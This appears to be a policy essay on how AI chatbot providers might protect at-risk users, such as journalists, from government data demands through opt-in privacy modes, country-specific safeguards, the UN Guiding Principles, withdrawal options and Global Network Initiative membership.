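Varying safeguards lets a provider reserve the inconvenient ones for people who need them. Facebook's hidden friend lists were worth the inconvenience in Kabul in August 2021, but they would have annoyed people in Copenhagen for little benefit. Varying safeguards also makes a company look for the users it tends to forget. Marlena Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law argues that companies should assess AI risks use by use and identify the people most vulnerable to each (reported in Yang 2026, *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence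 and Impact Assessments*). She thinks frontier AI companies often overlook people outside rich countries.

The main difficulty is that extra protection can mark the people who have it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot has a million users in one country and 2% of them are at risk from the government. The provider offers a protective mode that keeps no history, and 60% of the people at risk switch it on, as do 3% of everyone else. About 29% of the people using the mode are then at risk, compared with 2% of all users.

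| Invented example | All users | Mode on | Mode off |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 20,000 | 12,000 | 8,000 |
| Not at risk | 980,000 | 29,400 | 950,600 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 41,400 | 958,600 |

The share of people using the mode who are at risk is

12,000 ÷ (12,000 + 29,400) = 12,000 ÷ 41,400 ≈ 29%.

A state that can see who has the mode on can therefore narrow its search considerably. A user picked at random would have a 2% chance of being someone it was looking for, compared with 29% for a user picked from those with the mode on. The state could investigate 41,400 people instead of a million and still reach 60% of its targets, and 29,400 people who had done nothing to interest it would also come under suspicion.

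If the provider switched the mode on for the whole country, 20,000 of the 1,000,000 people using it, or 2%, would be at risk, which the state already knew. People could still switch it off, but that would mostly reveal that they wanted to keep their history.

The result depends heavily on how many ordinary users choose the mode. If 30% of ordinary users chose it instead of 3%, it would have 306,000 users, only about 4% of whom would be at risk. A provider should therefore promote the mode for everyday uses, such as privacy from a nosy brother who shares the phone, and not as a tool for dissidents. The provider could also keep no record of the mode on its servers, although an officer holding the phone would still notice that the history was empty.

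The journalist may still have good reason to turn the mode on. It makes her more likely to attract attention, but it leaves less for the police to find when they look. She is safer with it on if a court needs evidence to convict her, but in more danger if the police arrest people on suspicion alone. She can judge this better than the provider can, as long as it tells her that others may be able to see the setting.

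A provider might instead try to detect who is at risk. Yang cites research in which language models inferred location, income and sex from real Reddit profiles, even anonymous ones, with up to 85% accuracy. A provider could probably guess fairly well which of its users are dissidents, but doing so would create a list of them, which is about the most dangerous record it could hold. Turning on protections for a whole country avoids such a list, but someone has to choose the countries.

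### Obeying each country's law

Companies that follow local law can reasonably say that they shouldn't overrule a parliament. People in Brazil or Germany can vote out a government that wrote a law they dislike, but they have no such power over the executives of an AI company. Officials and judges also know more than a reviewer in San Francisco about which local slogans have preceded violence. And a provider that obeys the law is less likely to lose its licence, so its users are more likely to keep the service.

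But this policy lets the journalist's adversary, her own government, decide what safeguards she gets. Users in the countries with the harshest laws would get the least protection. The policy also doesn't settle every case, because an Emirati order might demand content that American law forbids a company to disclose.

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) cover states' duty to protect human rights, companies' responsibility to respect them, and victims' access to a remedy. The principles aren't a treaty, and no court can punish a company simply for ignoring them. But many large technology companies have endorsed them, and the Oversight Board applies them to AI providers.

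Under Principle 23, companies should obey applicable laws and respect internationally recognised human rights wherever they operate. When the two conflict, companies should "seek ways to honour the principles" of those rights. They should also treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses, such as torture, as a legal compliance issue, not just a reputational one.

The UN's commentary, reproduced in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 23*, adds that every company has the same responsibility in every country. If local conditions make it impossible to meet that responsibility fully, the company should meet it as far as it can and be able to show what it did. It will often need advice from independent experts.

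The Principles therefore set a uniform goal but let companies use different methods in different places. BIICL, a British institute for international and comparative law, lists several responses to conflicting laws: complying in another way, challenging the law in court, delaying, "responsible non-compliance" and leaving the country. If Egypt ordered OpenAI to name everyone who asked about a demonstration, OpenAI could ask for a narrower order, insist on the treaty process or refuse. If it had already redesigned its storage so that it held no names, it could comply without identifying anyone.

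Reuters Events says the Principles provide only "a partial answer", which seems fair. They don't specify how much money a company should be willing to lose, so a company with a large business in China can easily conclude that very little is possible there. The expectation that companies demonstrate their efforts is harder to evade. Apple's figures for China don't meet it because they leave out the local operator's role, though in Britain secrecy law would have prevented Apple from meeting it.

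### Leaving when the minimum can't be kept

Users can't rely on a provider's minimum safeguards if it drops them whenever a government pushes hard enough. A credible threat to leave the country may protect those safeguards, because a government that blocks or drives out a popular chatbot has to answer to millions of annoyed citizens. If the threat fails, leaving at least stops the company from supplying new evidence against its users, the kind Yahoo supplied when it helped Chinese police identify Shi Tao.

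However, users may be worse off if a provider leaves their country. If OpenAI left Egypt, the journalist might have to use a local chatbot that had to share its logs with the police. A government that mainly wants to control information may be pleased to see a foreign provider go, so threatening to leave is least effective against the governments most likely to provoke the threat.

A provider could close its local office, remove its servers and stop selling to ministries, but keep serving users there from abroad until the state blocked it. The police would then have no local staff to threaten and no machines to seize. This partial withdrawal might break a law that requires a local representative, and the provider would lose its most profitable customers, but it would protect ordinary users better than a full withdrawal. OpenAI and Anthropic usually block access themselves in countries they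 don't serve, although American sanctions explain some of those blocks.

The provider should publish its minimum safeguards before it enters a country. It could promise, for example, never to give a state-owned operator the encryption keys to users' conversations, and never to present a censored answer as complete. Otherwise it will have to decide what it can't accept when it already has offices, investors and millions of users to lose.

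### Who would call a government an adversary

A provider that adds protections by country needs a way to choose the countries. It could use a published index, examine whether each country's courts are independent, or rely on its own judgement.

Freedom House, an American nonprofit, publishes the best-known ratings, and the Oversight Board relied on them when it tested AI models. Because the ratings come from outside OpenAI and use the same criteria for every country, a government would find it harder to complain that the company had singled it out. But they appear only once a year. Freedom House launched its latest internet report on October 22 (Hendrix, 2026, *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet*), and past editions covered the year to the end of May. On that schedule, a crackdown that began in June 2026 wouldn't affect a country's score until the autumn of 2027.

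South Korea shows how quickly a democracy can change. Late on December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. A military decree banned political activity and put the media under military control. Parliament voted within three hours to end martial law, and the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later.

A provider could not have relied on an annual rating that night. A test of court independence would have failed too, because South Korea's courts were independent but hadn't yet had time to act. A provider's own staff could have read the news, stopped answering requests from the military and reversed the decision in the morning. Company judgement works best in a case like this, because the pause would have done almost no harm if the staff had overreacted.

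The United States is also difficult because a national score can't distinguish between states with different laws. Suppose a Texas prosecutor wants the ChatGPT history of someone suspected of supplying abortion pills, which a California resident could do legally in her own state. Texas judges can reject a badly drafted warrant, but they still have to apply Texas law, so their independence doesn't help a user whose problem is the law itself.

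The company's judgement might help, but only if the company has made a decision. OpenAI accepts legal process under American "federal or local law", so a warrant from either state could qualify. It doesn't appear to have said whether an abortion prosecution would fail its human rights test. California has partly decided the question for companies based there. Since 2022 it has barred its electronic communications companies from handing over records under another state's warrant if the warrant concerns an abortion that California law allows.

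A list of hostile countries would also miss many threats elsewhere. Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) finds that governments "across the ideological spectrum" are putting up barriers to information and expression online.

The company also has a serious conflict of interest in deciding which governments are adversaries. An executive who has just accepted Emirati investment won't want to classify the Emirates as one. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* (2025) counts investment, procurement, informal influence, and formal and informal rules among the ways governments intervene in AI. A government could use any of these to avoid being classified as an adversary.

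Providers would do better to base most decisions on requests and events than on how a country is labeled. A provider could refuse any government's requests that concern peaceful criticism or abortion, including requests from its own government. It could add protections after events that anyone can observe, such as a coup, a declaration of martial law or a nationwide internet shutdown. Police can still lie about what they are investigating, and repression that increases slowly may never trigger the added protections. An annual index is more useful for slow change, because it can prompt the provider to review a country it has become used to.

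### The Global Network Initiative

Companies have already agreed on some common rules for handling government demands. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), which began in 2008, brings together technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors. It had grown to 125 members by the end of 2025, according to its *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

Company members commit to principles on free expression and privacy. Under the accompanying guidelines, they should ask governments to put demands in writing and cite a legal basis, interpret the demands narrowly, and consider challenging those that conflict with human rights. They should also assess the risks of collecting and storing data in each country. The standard is uniform, but a company following it would store less data in Egypt than in Norway if it couldn't keep the data equally safe in both.

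The Global Network Initiative advises AI companies to uphold international standards even where national rules fall short, and to check whether government demands are legal, legitimate and necessary. It also urges governments to let people use AI in ways that protect their identity, including through encryption, and to keep retention requirements to a minimum.

To check compliance, an independent assessor examines a company's procedures and how it handled a selection of real cases. Members of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) then decide whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow the principles and improving over time. GNI's *The GNI Principles at Work* (2023) covers 11 companies, all of which passed.

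The Global Network Initiative (GNI) assessed six more organizations in 2025: Google, Meta, Zoom, Verizon, the African telecoms company MTN and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (2026) reports that the assessments led to recommendations that MTN simplify its human rights playbook for regional staff who aren't experts, and that Wikimedia write down how it responds to different governments so that it treats their demands consistently. Microsoft was among the companies due for assessment in 2026, and GNI will publish those results in 2027.

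Google, Meta and Microsoft all develop AI, but they joined the Global Network Initiative when they were known for other products. OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have joined. The group's *Membership* lists no AI developer among the new members between October 2024 and November 2025. The newest company member is AppLogic Networks, formerly Sandvine, which joined in November 2026 after a year as an observer, according to the group's *News & Media Releases*. In 2024 the American government put Sandvine on a trade blacklist because Egypt had used its equipment for censorship and surveillance, then removed it after the company promised reforms.

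OpenAI or Anthropic could start with the same observer year. Global Network Initiative's *Join GNI* says that observers pay 30% of the full fee and stay outside the accountability process. Full membership would be more useful to the journalist, because an assessor could examine, in confidence, how OpenAI had handled requests from Egypt. Outsiders can't do this with OpenAI's published figures.

Some former members have doubted that GNI can hold companies to account. EFF left in 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA, because it no longer believed that the corporate members could speak freely about their security and privacy systems. New York University's Center for Business and Human Rights left in 2016 and argued that GNI lacked clear standards for judging what companies did.

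The second criticism still has force. A company can make good-faith efforts and still hand over data that puts someone in prison. GNI can't fine its members, and it relies partly on their fees. When every company passes, users can't tell which one would protect them best. Confidential review lets assessors see things that companies would never publish, so GNI is worth joining, but membership shouldn't replace country-by-country figures.

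### What each decision-maker knows and can put right

Six groups have some claim to decide which safeguards a user gets.

| Decision-maker | Knows most about | Answers to | If it makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host government | Local crime, language and law | Its voters, if elections are free | Voters and judges can correct it, but often not in a dictatorship |
| Home government | Other states and their intelligence services | Its own citizens, not foreign users | Companies and citizens can sue or vote |
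| Courts | The facts of a particular case | The law and higher courts | Someone can appeal, if they know about the case |
| Company | Its systems and the demands it receives | Owners, customers and regulators | It can change a rule in hours but can't recall data |
| Outside board | Human rights standards and patterns across cases | Its charter, and sometimes its funders | It can revise its advice, which the company may ignore |
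| User | The danger to herself and the people she knows | Herself and anyone she exposes | She can change a setting, but not after an arrest |

Host governments have the strongest claim to speak for users where voters can remove them and independent judges review their demands. That gives them authority over crimes in their own country, but not over people elsewhere. The first British order to Apple reportedly would have reached people outside Britain. Where neither condition holds, a government's claim to speak for the user is very weak.

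Home governments can change a company's behaviour abroad quickly, as the Sandvine case shows. According to the UN commentary republished by Shift, a business and human rights nonprofit, they have strong reasons to set out what they expect from their companies abroad. Few have done so for conflicts of law. Global NAPs compared 19 countries' plans for carrying out the Guiding Principles and found that 17, including the American one, contained no reference to Principle 23. Norway gave more practical advice in its plan, encouraging companies to contact an embassy or the foreign ministry if a host government demanded something that seemed to conflict with international guidelines, such as keeping certain information secret. But a home government can itself be the adversary, and Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department shows that it has more ways to punish a company than Egypt does.

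Courts are the best place to weigh one person's privacy against one investigation, because a judge can hear both sides. They work badly if the user doesn't know about the demand, and they can take years to settle a general rule, as in Apple's British case.

An outside board can consider more than a court can. Meta must follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts but only has to respond to the Board's broader recommendations. It still adopts some of them. In 2024, it adopted the Board's guidance on telling users why it had removed their posts, including when a government had asked for the removal. No board appears to have similar power over OpenAI or Anthropic. Such a board could check their rules for different countries and a sample of their past disclosures, but it would usually be too slow to rule on an urgent request.

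Users should decide whether to take risks that are mostly their own, such as writing a flyer after reading a warning. They know less than the provider about what a government has demanded, so a default matters more than a menu of settings. They also can't consent for other people, such as a source named in a journalist's notes.

A provider can usually correct a mistaken delay by disclosing the conversation a week later, but it can never get a conversation back from the police. So a company should be free to pause disclosures immediately and without outside approval, as it could have done in Seoul. Before it discloses a conversation, it should normally need both an independent judge's order and its own human rights check, and it should warn the user if it can. Emergencies need an exception, and an outside board could review those disclosures afterwards.

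Deletion is also permanent, so before erasing a whole country's logs after a coup, a provider could give users a few days' warning and an easy way to save a copy that only they can read. That delay would be dangerous if soldiers were already inside the data centre, which is another reason to store conversations outside countries where this could happen.
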